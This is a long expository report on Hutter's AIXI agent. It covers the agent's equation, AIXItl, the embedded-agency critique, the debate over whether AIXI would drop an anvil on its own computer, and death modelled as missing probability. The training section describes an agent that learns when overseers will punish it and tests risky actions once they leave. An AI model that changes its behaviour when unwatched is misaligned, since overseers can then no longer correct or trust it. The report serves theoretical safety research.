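# AIXI and the puzzles of destruction, self-delusion and self-modification

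## How AIXI works and where it stands in relation to its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent starts out assuming only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. It considers every such program, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Nobody can run it, because the calculation never finishes, but the definition is precise enough for people to work out what such an agent would do in awkward situations.

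AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, prefer a device that feeds it false observations, or accept a change to its own code that makes it stupid. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, posed some of these puzzles. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who work with Hutter's mathematics, posed others. Hutter, his students and his co-authors have supplied most of the replies.

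### Actions and percepts

In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment then returns a percept consisting of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every move in between. Since the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of $m$ cycles, not just the next reward, it can give up a pawn now to win the game later.

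*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as Turing machines, the standard idealisation of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent writes its action on one shared tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on another. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". The environment can therefore influence the agent only by sending it percepts, and cannot alter a symbol in the middle of the agent's reasoning. This separation is a harmless assumption for a chess program, but it is false for a robot whose processor sits in the same room as its hands.

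### Weighting programs by length

If the agent knew which environment it faced, it could choose well by searching a large tree of possible futures. It doesn't know, so it needs a starting probability for each environment it might be in. Hutter took these probabilities from Ray Solomonoff's general theory of prediction, published in 1964.

Take a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the coins spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. A given 10-bit program turns up once in 1,024 tries, a given 20-bit program about once in a million. Solomonoff's probability for a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

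$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, and the sum, called the universal prior, runs over the programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$. The prior includes every explanation that fits the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant, the size of a program that translates from one machine to the other.

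In principle, this method predicts very well. The error at each step is one minus the probability that the universal prior gave to the symbol that actually came. Hutter shows that if the true sequence is computable and its shortest program has $K$ bits, the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$, or about 347 for a 1,000-bit program. Because this total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero.

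An agent also acts, so Hutter makes each hypothesis a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, again with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line. Write $e_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$ (the observation $o_i$ together with the reward $r_i$), and let the subscript $1{:}m$ mark a whole sequence from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. The action in cycle $k$ is then

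$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The early part of that sequence is the actual history, so a program that gets any past percept wrong drops out of the sum, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

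The term in square brackets is the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. It leaves out rewards already received, since no action can change them.

Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the bracket. Each $\sum_e$ averages over the percepts the environment might send, and each $\max_a$ assumes that the agent will then take the best action available. The order matters because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the best present action, whereas a $\max$ would return that action's value. The designer has to fix the lifetime $m$; versions with an unlimited lifetime discount distant rewards instead.

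### A worked example

Suppose there are only two environment programs, instead of the infinitely many that AIXI considers. The agent has two buttons, Left and Right, and acts for two steps. Each percept is just a reward.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of the total | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/5 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that looked only one step ahead would press Left, which gives a guaranteed reward of 5. Right has an expected reward of $\tfrac45\cdot 3+\tfrac15\cdot 10 = 4.4$.

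AIXI looks two steps ahead. If it opens with Left, it receives 5 under either program, so both survive and it faces the same choice again with the same odds. It presses Left a second time, for a total of 10. If it opens with Right, the percept tells the programs apart. A reward of 3 rules out B; the best second press is then Left, for a total of 8. A reward of 10 rules out A; the best second press is Right again, for a total of 20. The expected total is $\tfrac45\cdot 8+\tfrac15\cdot 20 = 10.4$, which beats 10, so AIXI opens with Right. (The equation works with the raw weights and gets 1.625 for Right against 1.5625 for Left, which is the same comparison before dividing by the total weight of 5/32.)

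Say the percept is 3. The agent updates by Bayes' rule, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write for any set of hypotheses $\sigma$ with prior weights $w_\sigma$ and data $x$ as

$$w(\sigma\mid x)=\frac{w_\sigma\,\sigma(x)}{\sum_{\sigma'}w_{\sigma'}\,\sigma'(x)}$$

Program A gave the reward of 3 probability one and program B gave it probability zero, so A now has all the weight, and the agent presses Left for its last reward of 5. If B had been a noisy environment in which Right pays 10 half the time and 3 the other half, the same percept would have reduced B's weight without eliminating it, leaving A with 8/9 of the weight and B with 1/9.

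The agent tried Right partly to learn what it does, because that information could change its second press. It needed no separate reward for curiosity. But this result depends on the length of B. If B were one bit longer, its share would fall to 1/9, and opening with Right would be worth about 9.3, compared with 10 for opening with Left. AIXI would then press Left twice, receive 5 each time whichever program is true, and never learn what Right does. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful. Its expectations depend on the prior until experience corrects them, and an agent that avoids an action gets little experience of it.

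### Three assumptions behind the puzzles

The agent computes outside its environment. The environment program receives actions and returns percepts, and it contains no copy of the agent's work tape that it could damage or rewrite. It can change an action's effects, for example by ignoring the action or by moving the right arm when the agent commands the left, but in this model it can't change how the agent computes its next command. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, found the same separation throughout the earlier work on universal agents, including work that accounted for limited computing power.

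AIXI's goal is a function of what it receives. The reward arrives on the input tape as part of the percept, and the bracket in the equation adds up only these rewards. Hutter designed it this way because he expected people to be part of the environment and to use the reward to tell the agent what is good and what is wrong. But the equation has no term for those people or for the task they had in mind when they set the reward. If two environments return the same percepts for the same actions, AIXI has no reason to prefer either, even if the worlds behind those percepts are very different.

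AIXI is also incomputable. Evaluating the last sum in the equation exactly requires knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever output a given history, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. A computer could approach AIXI's choice by calculating for longer and longer, but it could not determine when it had reached that choice. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, so none of them can contain a complete working copy of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Orseau, list this among the theory's shortcomings, noting that AIXI can't consider itself or other AIXI agents as part of the environment.

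AIXI's position outside its world is separate from its incomputability. A computable agent can also be modelled with a private work tape, as Hutter did with AIXItl, described below.

### Cartesian and embedded agents

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division between mind and matter, because nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy. AIXI is usually compared to a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, name the player Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He can lose, but nothing in the game can injure his brain, so he never has to think about his brain.

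Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Her code, memory and computation are part of the environment, and the environment can change them. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts are similar to the parts of the environment. These properties cause problems for the method in the worked example above. Emmy can't start with a list of complete possible worlds and rule them out, because not even one complete world fits inside her head. She also can't treat her action as an input from outside the world, because which action she takes is a fact about that world.

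In MIRI's *New report* (2015), an abstract of work by Nate Soares describes the learning half of this difficulty. The agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that both contains and computes the agent. Meulemans and colleagues distinguish agents by what they assign probabilities to. A Cartesian agent (they say "decoupled") has beliefs about environments and predicts percepts given its actions. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. It therefore has to predict its own behaviour, and its actions can count as evidence about the rest of the world.

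The word "embedded" can mislead in the older papers. When Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI is "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", he meant that it interacts with one. In 2012 he imagined ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, controlled by AIXI and given a reward that depends partly on its battery level. Such a robot has limbs in the world and can run out of power there, but it is still a Cartesian agent in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, because the equation that picks its actions describes a calculation on a private tape.

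### What AIXItl changes and what it keeps

Hutter designed AIXItl to get around AIXI's incomputability. It limits computing time per cycle to $t$ and program length to $l$. AIXI averages over environments directly, whereas AIXItl selects among policies, which are themselves programs. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. To rule out overestimates, Hutter admits only programs with a mathematical proof that the estimate never exceeds the program's true expected reward under the universal prior.

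The procedure in Hutter's 2003 article goes as follows.

1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of a chosen length $l_P$, check which of them are valid proofs of this kind, and keep the programs they vouch for.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history for $t$ steps. If one has not answered by then, set its claim to zero.
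4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Every step is finite, so a computer could in principle carry it out. Hutter shows that no program within the limits, and with a short enough proof, ever outputs a higher claimed value than the one AIXItl selects. AIXItl needs computing time of order $t\cdot 2^l$ in each cycle, and much more time at the start to check the proofs. With $l$ at 100 bits, too short for most useful programs, the factor $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$. Hutter also points out a weakness that faster hardware would not fix. AIXItl never selects a program that lacks a manageable proof of what its moves are worth, even if it plays superb chess.

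MC-AIXI-CTW is a practical approximation of AIXI. It replaces the sum over all programs with an efficient method from data compression, and the full search over futures with random sampling. By 2012, Hutter had reported that it learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

AIXItl gives up only one of the three assumptions, incomputability. A program can reproduce AIXItl, so a computable environment could contain a machine that runs it. The reward still arrives as part of the percept, and the universal prior is still the standard for every claim. The agent also remains separate from its world. When AIXItl compares two policies, it compares the rewards each would collect if its program kept running undisturbed through all the remaining cycles. On a physical machine, the program can be disturbed, including by the agent's own actions.

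## The anvil problem: would AIXI destroy its own computer?

The best-known example of such a disturbance is an anvil. It comes from the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Qualitatively Confused*, where someone remarked that with enough computing time, people could build a working AI out of AIXItl. Yudkowsky replied that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity, to test some hypothesis on which the anvil brings reward. They would do this, he wrote, because they can't conceive of an outside event changing the structure of their own computation. He added that AIXI could not even understand drugs, let alone suicide.

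The comment is only a few sentences long, and it runs together a claim about what AIXI can represent and a claim about what it will do. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that receives actions and returns percepts. None of them contains AIXI's own computation.
2. So AIXI has no hypothesis on which an anvil ends or alters that computation.
3. When AIXI works out what would follow the anvil, it therefore considers only futures in which it goes on receiving percepts and choosing the best action.
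4. In some of those futures, the anvil leads to high reward.
5. Sooner or later AIXI will find this worth checking, and will drop the anvil.

An agent could lack any concept of death and still leave the anvil alone because it expects the anvil to bring low reward. So even if the first three steps are right, the last one needs separate support. Step 4 holds because AIXI considers every computable environment, and some of them give reward after an anvil falls. Step 5 depends on the probabilities AIXI assigns to the environments and the rewards it expects in them.

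Suppose AIXI earns 1 per cycle and has 1,001 cycles left. Dropping the anvil takes one cycle, which earns nothing. Let $p$ be the probability AIXI gives to the hypothesis that dropping the anvil unlocks a reward of 10 in every later cycle. If AIXI expects to keep earning 1 per cycle when that hypothesis is false, its expected total reward is $10{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p)$ for dropping the anvil and 1,001 for leaving it alone. It would then drop the anvil for any $p$ above 1 in 9,000. If AIXI instead expects to earn zero forever when the hypothesis is false, the expected reward for dropping the anvil is only $10{,}000p$, and $p$ has to exceed about 1 in 10. Most of the disagreement about the anvil is over which calculation AIXI would make.

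AIXI's equation does not assume that the agent always gets a chance to win back what it loses, although Yudkowsky wrote that it does. He seems to have had in mind the experiment in which AIXI loses little. A program that gives no reward forever after one wrong move is computable, so AIXI includes it among its hypotheses and takes it into account when planning. Whether mistakes are recoverable matters for the guarantees that an agent will eventually do as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

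"Sooner or later" is also doubtful, because AIXI doesn't test every hypothesis. In the two-button example above, one extra bit in program B was enough to keep AIXI from ever pressing Right.

### Why AIXI might expect to survive

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) gives the argument at length, as a dialogue between a critic named Rob and a fictional defender of AIXI named Xia. Rob speaks for Yudkowsky and for Bensinger, a blogger who later joined MIRI's staff. In an earlier post, *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, Bensinger called the problem "immortalism". AIXI weighs the percepts it might receive after something smashes its hardware, but never considers that it might receive none.

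Xia asks what AIXI would expect to see just after the anvil lands. Rob thinks it depends on the agent's past. If it has spent its whole life in a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If grit sometimes gets on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. It might even expect to lift heavier objects without its clumsy robot body.

Xia's obvious repair is to add programs that halt, so that AIXI can consider the possibility that its percepts stop. (The universal prior already contains programs that stop producing output, as the next section explains.) Rob answers that such programs would get too little weight. Take the shortest program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen, with a length of $\ell$ bits, and a copy of it with one added instruction: halt when an anvil fills the camera's view. Say the instruction costs 20 bits. Both programs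 have predicted every percept so far, so Bayes' rule has treated them alike, and the ratio of their weights is still what it was at the start:

$$\frac{w(\text{halts}\mid x)}{w(\text{continues}\mid x)}=\frac{2^{-(\ell+20)}}{2^{-\ell}}=2^{-20}$$

That is about one in a million. Only the anvil's fall could distinguish these two programs, and by then no agent is left to update. Xia also suggests a special DEATH symbol that repeats forever once printed, and Rob makes the same objection.

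Xia replies that AIXI can expect an endless blank it has never seen. Shown the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, its method of prediction would give a high probability to 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Rob concedes the example but says a real agent's history looks nothing like it. By the time AIXI stands at the edge of a cliff, its memory holds many ups and downs, and every run of zeros and every punishment in it has eventually ended. He compares AIXI to someone whose toaster has burned and cut them in a string of freak accidents one morning, and who would be wary of the toaster but would hardly conclude that the next slice of toast will end the universe.

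This argument depends on an assumption about what the shortest program looks like. Rob imagines a program that generates a stream of percepts and needs extra bits to represent death. A commenter called Cyan, replying to Bensinger, thought that predicting survival would take the extra bits instead. After enough experience, the shortest program might be a simulation of the physical world, together with a rule for reading AIXI's percepts off one particular chip. In that simulation, an anvil crushes the chip like anything else. To predict that AIXI goes on seeing the laboratory afterwards, a program would need an exception for that chip.

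Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every useful program has to treat the chip as special, because it has to specify where the percepts come from. That is true, but a rule for finding the chip doesn't supply pictures of the laboratory after the chip is destroyed. The rule might return blanks, noise, or data from whatever now lies in that spot. Bensinger had argued in his earlier post that noise is a simpler prediction than a permanent blank. He may be right, but AIXI can avoid its death without predicting it accurately, as long as it expects less reward from the noise than from continuing to run.

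So Cyan's program leads to something like the expensive experiment, where $p$ must exceed 1 in 10, and Rob's leads to the cheap one. Nobody has shown which program is shorter, and that can depend on the choice of universal machine. This choice makes little difference to long-run prediction, because it changes program lengths only by a constant. But AIXI can't undo its decision about the anvil, and a constant of 20 bits could determine what it decides. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses unlucky or adversarial choices of universal machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

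### Teaching AIXI to fear the anvil

Xia also proposes leaving the prior unchanged and using rewards to teach AIXI to avoid danger. The people who control the reward signal could lower it a little whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil, and raise it whenever AIXI moves away from a volcano. AIXI would not need to understand why. Its teachers would not have to cover every danger either, because AIXI is extremely good at generalising. Xia says that once AIXI has been shown eight deadly things that hurt more as they come closer, it will predict that a ninth does too.

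One difficulty Rob raises in Bensinger's dialogue is that AIXI would learn to predict when its programmers will press the punishment button, and therefore what they consider dangerous. If they would overlook a threat because it is so exotic, AIXI may correctly predict that nobody will press the button, and take the dangerous action.

The size of the punishments is another difficulty. A series of small penalties on the way to a cliff won't deter an agent that assigns enough probability to a huge reward at the bottom. To outweigh that possible reward, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and avoiding it might then dominate the agent's behavior.

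The agent will also notice that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment. When the people have left, it has reason to test whether approaching the cliff edge still brings punishment. It finds that it doesn't, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the edge. Some jobs also make it impossible to keep AIXI away from the danger. A robot that rescues mountain climbers, for example, has to work next to cliffs.

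These are good reasons to doubt that training would be enough, but weaker reasons to expect a disaster. When AIXI finds that nobody punishes it at the cliff edge, it loses a reason to stay back but doesn't gain a reason to jump. Whether it jumps then depends, as it would have without the training, on what it expects to find at the bottom.

Xia also suggests deleting every hypothesis on which rewards continue after clear signs of imminent death. Rob asks how anyone would write that down, since the programmers would have to list in advance every sequence of camera images that could come just before a death. Xia then suggests starting AIXI off in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Rob replies that an agent with one large false belief will probably acquire others. And if AIXI is free to investigate, it may work out that its time in hell had nothing to do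 with anvils.

### A screen that stays black

Bensinger showed drafts of his posts to three AIXI researchers and published their comments anonymously. One of them imagined AIXI running on a fantastic new chip inside a robot with sensors, motors and a radio receiver for rewards. This researcher saw no real distinction between an end to all percepts and an endless run of the percept "black" with a fixed reward, which could be neutral or the worst possible. A program can output "black" forever after the anvil lands, so AIXI's hypotheses include that future. The researcher wrote that calling it "death" is a bit arbitrary.

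The same researcher dealt with damage to the chip in a similar way. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, the damage gives action $a_1$ the effect that $a_2$ used to have. This just defines a different environment. AIXI will think it took $a_1$, see the wrong arm move, and learn from that. Any computable distortion of its actions or sensors is already among its hypotheses. If the distortion is incomputable, AIXI can't understand it, but neither can any computable agent.

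This reply is strong for outright destruction. Step 2 is still literally true, because AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own computation ends. But it does have a hypothesis in which, after the anvil falls, its actions have no effect and it sees only black. An agent that believed this and wanted reward would leave the anvil alone if the reward attached to "black" were low enough. So the first three steps don't show that AIXI has a blind spot that would inevitably lead it to destroy its computer.

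The reply doesn't settle how much weight the black screen gets, and Rob's halting argument was about weight. He also argues that one of AIXI's programs simulates a human scientist who understands what anvils do to computers. AIXI will follow the scientist's predictions only if that program has more weight than its rivals, which may have predicted the past just as well.

The reply also works less well for partial damage. When AIXI commands one arm and the other moves, AIXI has still issued a correct command, which the environment then distorts. If the damage reaches the calculation itself, the machine may never produce the correct command. V_V, another commenter on the dialogue, pointed out that a program can cover this case too, by ignoring AIXI's later actions and handing control to a subroutine, AGENT, which simulates the physical machine. If dropping an anvil would damage AGENT and so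 lower the rewards, AIXI can take that into account in advance. However, the undamaged AGENT can only approximate AIXI, since no program can compute AIXI exactly.

### Body and brain

Hutter's view is known mostly through Cole Wyeth, his co-author on the embeddedness paper, who has discussed the anvil problem with him over several years. In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Wyeth reports that Hutter doesn't expect the problem to matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching its actions through its camera. For example, a person writing on paper can see their hand holding the pen and read the words. AIXI would learn about its hardware in the same way, "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits".

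That is a large exception, since the anvil would hit exactly that part. But AIXI could learn about that part from the outside. A commenter called dankane asked what happens when AIXI finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. Bensinger answered that AIXI would treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and that people experiment less carefully on their tools than on their own heads. Dankane replied that AIXI would still expect destroying BRAIN to stop its actions from affecting its percepts, which seems reason enough to be careful.

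Dankane has the stronger argument here. An agent that can earn rewards only through one remote-controlled robot has a strong reason to protect the robot, whether or not it thinks "this is me". AIXI might also get some relevant experience of losing hardware. Itaibn0 imagined an AIXI that runs on several linked machines in different places. Each time one breaks, the agent finds it can no longer see or act there, and it could extrapolate to the loss of the last machine.

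Rob answers this kind of argument by saying that AIXI might expect to keep affecting the world in some other way. He compares it to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete brain damage sets it free. Tyrrell McAllister, another commenter, finds the comparison unconvincing because people hold such beliefs far more confidently than the evidence warrants, and AIXI should be much better than people at weighing evidence.

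Wyeth also reports a second argument from Hutter, which draws the opposite conclusion from the same human dualists. For much of history people believed in a soul separate from the body, and they mostly got along fine. But people don't rely on their beliefs alone to stay alive. They also feel pain. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, and some go blind or lose limbs, even though they can know as much about anatomy as anyone else. Wyeth answers that engineers could give AIXI something like pain, using sensors that lower its reward when its body is at risk. This is a version of Xia's training proposal, but it avoids one of the difficulties Rob raised, because a sensor, unlike a human trainer, is always present.

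Orseau separated the body from the brain more carefully in a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Even in the usual framework, he said, an agent can predict that an anvil will kill it "in some sense". Its sensors and motors are part of the environment, so it can foresee that the anvil will destroy them and leave it unable to act or receive information or reward. The framework is quite safe to use as long as the brain never breaks or ages and can't be affected by drugs, alcohol, heat, acceleration or magnetic fields. Otherwise, the agent may end up computing differently from how it assumed it would when it made its plans. Orseau thought artificial agents would be especially exposed to this, because source code is easier to tamper with than a brain, and he expected an enormous number of attempts.

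If a robot carries its computer in its chest, an anvil dropped on it can destroy the body and the brain together. AIXI can foresee losing its camera and motors, and that may be enough to stop it from dropping the anvil. The problem is harder when the brain changes but the body looks fine, as with a fault on a server in another building or a few altered bits in memory. The drugs in Yudkowsky's comment are therefore a better example of AIXI's blind spot than the anvil, because a drug can change what a person decides to do while leaving their eyes and hands working.

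### Mistakes that no learner can take back

Several of AIXI's defenders thought the anvil problem had little to do with Cartesian dualism. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes crates around a warehouse, and a crate pushed into a corner can't be moved again. A player who has to learn this by trial and error, and can't restart, may make the level unwinnable on the first attempt. V_V argued that the anvil problem is of the same kind. If an agent's model of the world is still inaccurate and some actions are irreversible, it can make a fatal mistake, whether or not the model includes the agent. The researcher with the robot example agreed, saying that AIXI might not know the anvil is bad before dropping it, but that this is true of any learning agent, including humans.

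Bensinger wrote that there must be some way to do better than AIXI, because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan replied that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed Cyan's children long ago if their parents had not taken precautions and watched them. V_V thought that people survive in a world where mistakes can be irreversible through both inborn knowledge and teaching, and that something similar might work for AIXI.

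Bensinger responded by separating mistakes caused by a lack of data from mistakes caused by a bad prior. A newborn might drop an anvil on itself because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, and more experience will fix that. AIXI, he argued, starts with a prior that is wrong for any physical agent, and experience may never correct it. A person can learn that they are mortal by watching other people die, but AIXI can't learn the same from watching other machines break, because it has no way to count itself as one of them.

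This distinction is right, and it makes the critics' claim harder to defend. The anvil problem counts against AIXI in particular only if AIXI would still drop the anvil after the kind of education that makes a child safe. Bensinger accepted this, writing that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one.

AIXI can't learn from its own death, but it could learn from near misses, such as a broken camera or an unplugged motor, and from what happens to similar machines. A commenter called cromulented objected that when AIXI sees its twin crushed, its own percepts continue, so it has seen only one more event in the world. Another, matheist, suggested linking several agents so that each can read the others' percepts. If an anvil landed on one, the rest would receive garbage from it, which is direct evidence of what an anvil does to a stream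 of percepts. Whether an agent then expects the same for its own stream again depends on whether a program that describes all the machines with one rule is shorter than a program that makes an exception for one of them.

AIXI may also be safer to teach than a child. The researcher with the robot example noted that it explores no more than is strictly rational, "unlike human teens", so supervising it might be easier than parenting. Another of the three pointed out that AIXI and similar agents eventually stop exploring. This is usually considered a flaw, because in some environments such an agent settles for less reward than it could get. It is an advantage when the agent could destroy itself with an anvil, and a theorem discussed later in this report confirms that agents that never stop exploring are in more danger from traps.

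### What a proof would need

One of the three researchers thought that, with suitable experience, the probability AIXI assigns to its own death could come arbitrarily close to one. They called this "worth a formal (dis)proof" and added that verbal arguments about AIXI are seldom conclusive.

To prove that AIXI drops the anvil, someone would have to fix a universal machine, a history and a lifetime, and then show that expected reward is higher if AIXI drops the anvil than if it doesn't. This may not be hard with a free choice of universal machine, because some machine could give a very short code to a world in which dropping the anvil brings very high reward, though another could give an equally short code to a world in which it brings very low reward. A convincing result would have to hold for ordinary universal machines and for an agent that has already learned a reasonable amount about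 its world.

In the most recent attempt to turn AIXI's supposed failures into theorems, Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that predicts both its own actions and its percepts with a single universal distribution. They show that it can fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next percept, but only if an adversary chooses the actions. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself, and they prove nothing about agents that destroy their own hardware.

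Nobody has proved that AIXI would protect its computer or that it would destroy it. AIXI's prior might give too much weight to receiving a reward after the anvil falls, and nothing in the definition ensures that experience will correct this in time.

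## Death as missing probability

AIXI can consider a future in which its percepts stop, because the probabilities it gives to its possible next percepts add up to less than one. Suppose three programs fit its history, with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the total weight. Given the next action, the first program outputs a white image, the second outputs a black one, and the third loops forever and outputs nothing. AIXI then gives white a probability of 0.5 and black 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is not assigned to any percept.

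Mathematicians call a probability assignment that can fall short in this way a semimeasure. Under an ordinary probability measure, the probability that a sequence starts with $x$ equals the total probability of all the ways it can continue by one more symbol. A semimeasure $\nu$ only has to satisfy

$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_a \nu(xa)$$

No algorithm can identify all the silent programs, so anyone approximating the universal prior has to leave them in. For any history there is a program that outputs exactly that history and then nothing, so AIXI's shortfall is never zero. Solomonoff normalisation removes the shortfall by scaling up the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. White would go from 0.5 to 0.625, and black from 0.3 to 0.375. AIXI as Hutter defined it uses the unscaled probabilities.

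### A probability of dying

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed reading the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If no percept comes, the agent's policy has nothing to respond to, and the agent never acts again. They therefore define the probability of death in an environment $\nu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, as

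$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)$$

In the example above, this is 0.2. The definition is general enough to describe a constant risk of 1% per step, a risk that grows with age, or certain death after one particular action.

One could also model death as a trap, a state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for a reward-maximising agent if the repeated percept carries zero reward. They take an environment whose percepts may stop and assign the missing probability to a death percept with reward 0, which then repeats in every later cycle. The probabilities now add up to one, and every policy has the same expected reward as before, because the new futures contribute only zeros. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia had suggested that halting programs and a permanent DEATH symbol would serve the same purpose.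 The theorem confirms this, provided the symbol carries zero reward.

The proof weights each reward by the probability that the agent lives to receive it. The earlier equation for AIXI counts only programs that output every percept up to the end of the lifetime $m$, so it leaves out any future in which the agent dies early, along with the rewards the agent would have collected before dying. Suppose two cycles remain, and the agent is certain to receive 1 in the next cycle but then has an even chance of dying before it receives another 1. The earlier equation gives this a value of 1, and the version in the theorem gives 1.5. The two agree whenever the probabilities add up to one.

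### Subtracting 1 from every reward

The value of death is zero because of the arithmetic, not because a designer chose it, and it stays at zero when the designer changes the other rewards.

Take an agent that receives 0.5 at every step and discounts by a factor of 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Staying alive is worth

$$0.5+0.45+0.405+\cdots=\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=5$$

and death is worth 0. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that the agent receives −0.5 at every step. Staying alive is worth −5, death is still worth 0, and the agent prefers to die.

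Ordinarily, the probabilities add up to one, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same 10 points and leaves their ranking unchanged. If a designer built in an explicit death state and shifted its reward along with the others, the value of death would fall from 0 to −10, which is still worse than living. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number preserves the ranking even with a semimeasure.

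Martin and colleagues prove both halves of the reversal for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as another action offers some expected reward. If rewards are always negative and such a deadly action exists, the agent will take one. An agent whose rewards are never negative may still accept some risk of death. In the example with rewards of 0.5, it would accept up to about a 9% chance of dying to receive 1 instead of 0.5 once, since $(1-p)\cdot 5.5$ is greater than 5 for any $p$ below 1/11.

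They also suggest a use for the suicidal agent. People who fear that a machine might improve itself beyond anyone's control could give it only negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was competent enough. Nobody would have to list the forbidden behavior in advance. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is hard. The theorem also doesn't fully support the proposal, because it assumes the agent knows which actions end its percepts. An agent that is still learning might expect the negative rewards to continue after its computer is destroyed, and would then have no reason to destroy the computer.

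### Why AIXI grows more confident that it will survive

Imagine a risky world in which the percepts have a 10% chance of stopping at each step, and a safe version of the same world, obtained by normalisation, in which they never stop. Suppose AIXI starts by giving the two equal weight. Every step it survives was certain in the safe world but had only a 90% chance in the risky one. After $n$ steps, the ratio of their weights is

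$$\frac{w(\text{risky})}{w(\text{safe})}=0.9^{\,n}$$

After 50 steps this is about 0.005. If these are its only two hypotheses, AIXI puts its risk of dying at the next step at about 0.05%. If it is in the risky world, the actual risk is still 10%.

Martin and colleagues prove that this ratio never rises on any history, and that it falls each time AIXI survives a step at which it could have died. They also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk tends to zero along the path it actually follows. This happens in risky environments as well as safe ones, so AIXI may badly underestimate its risk.

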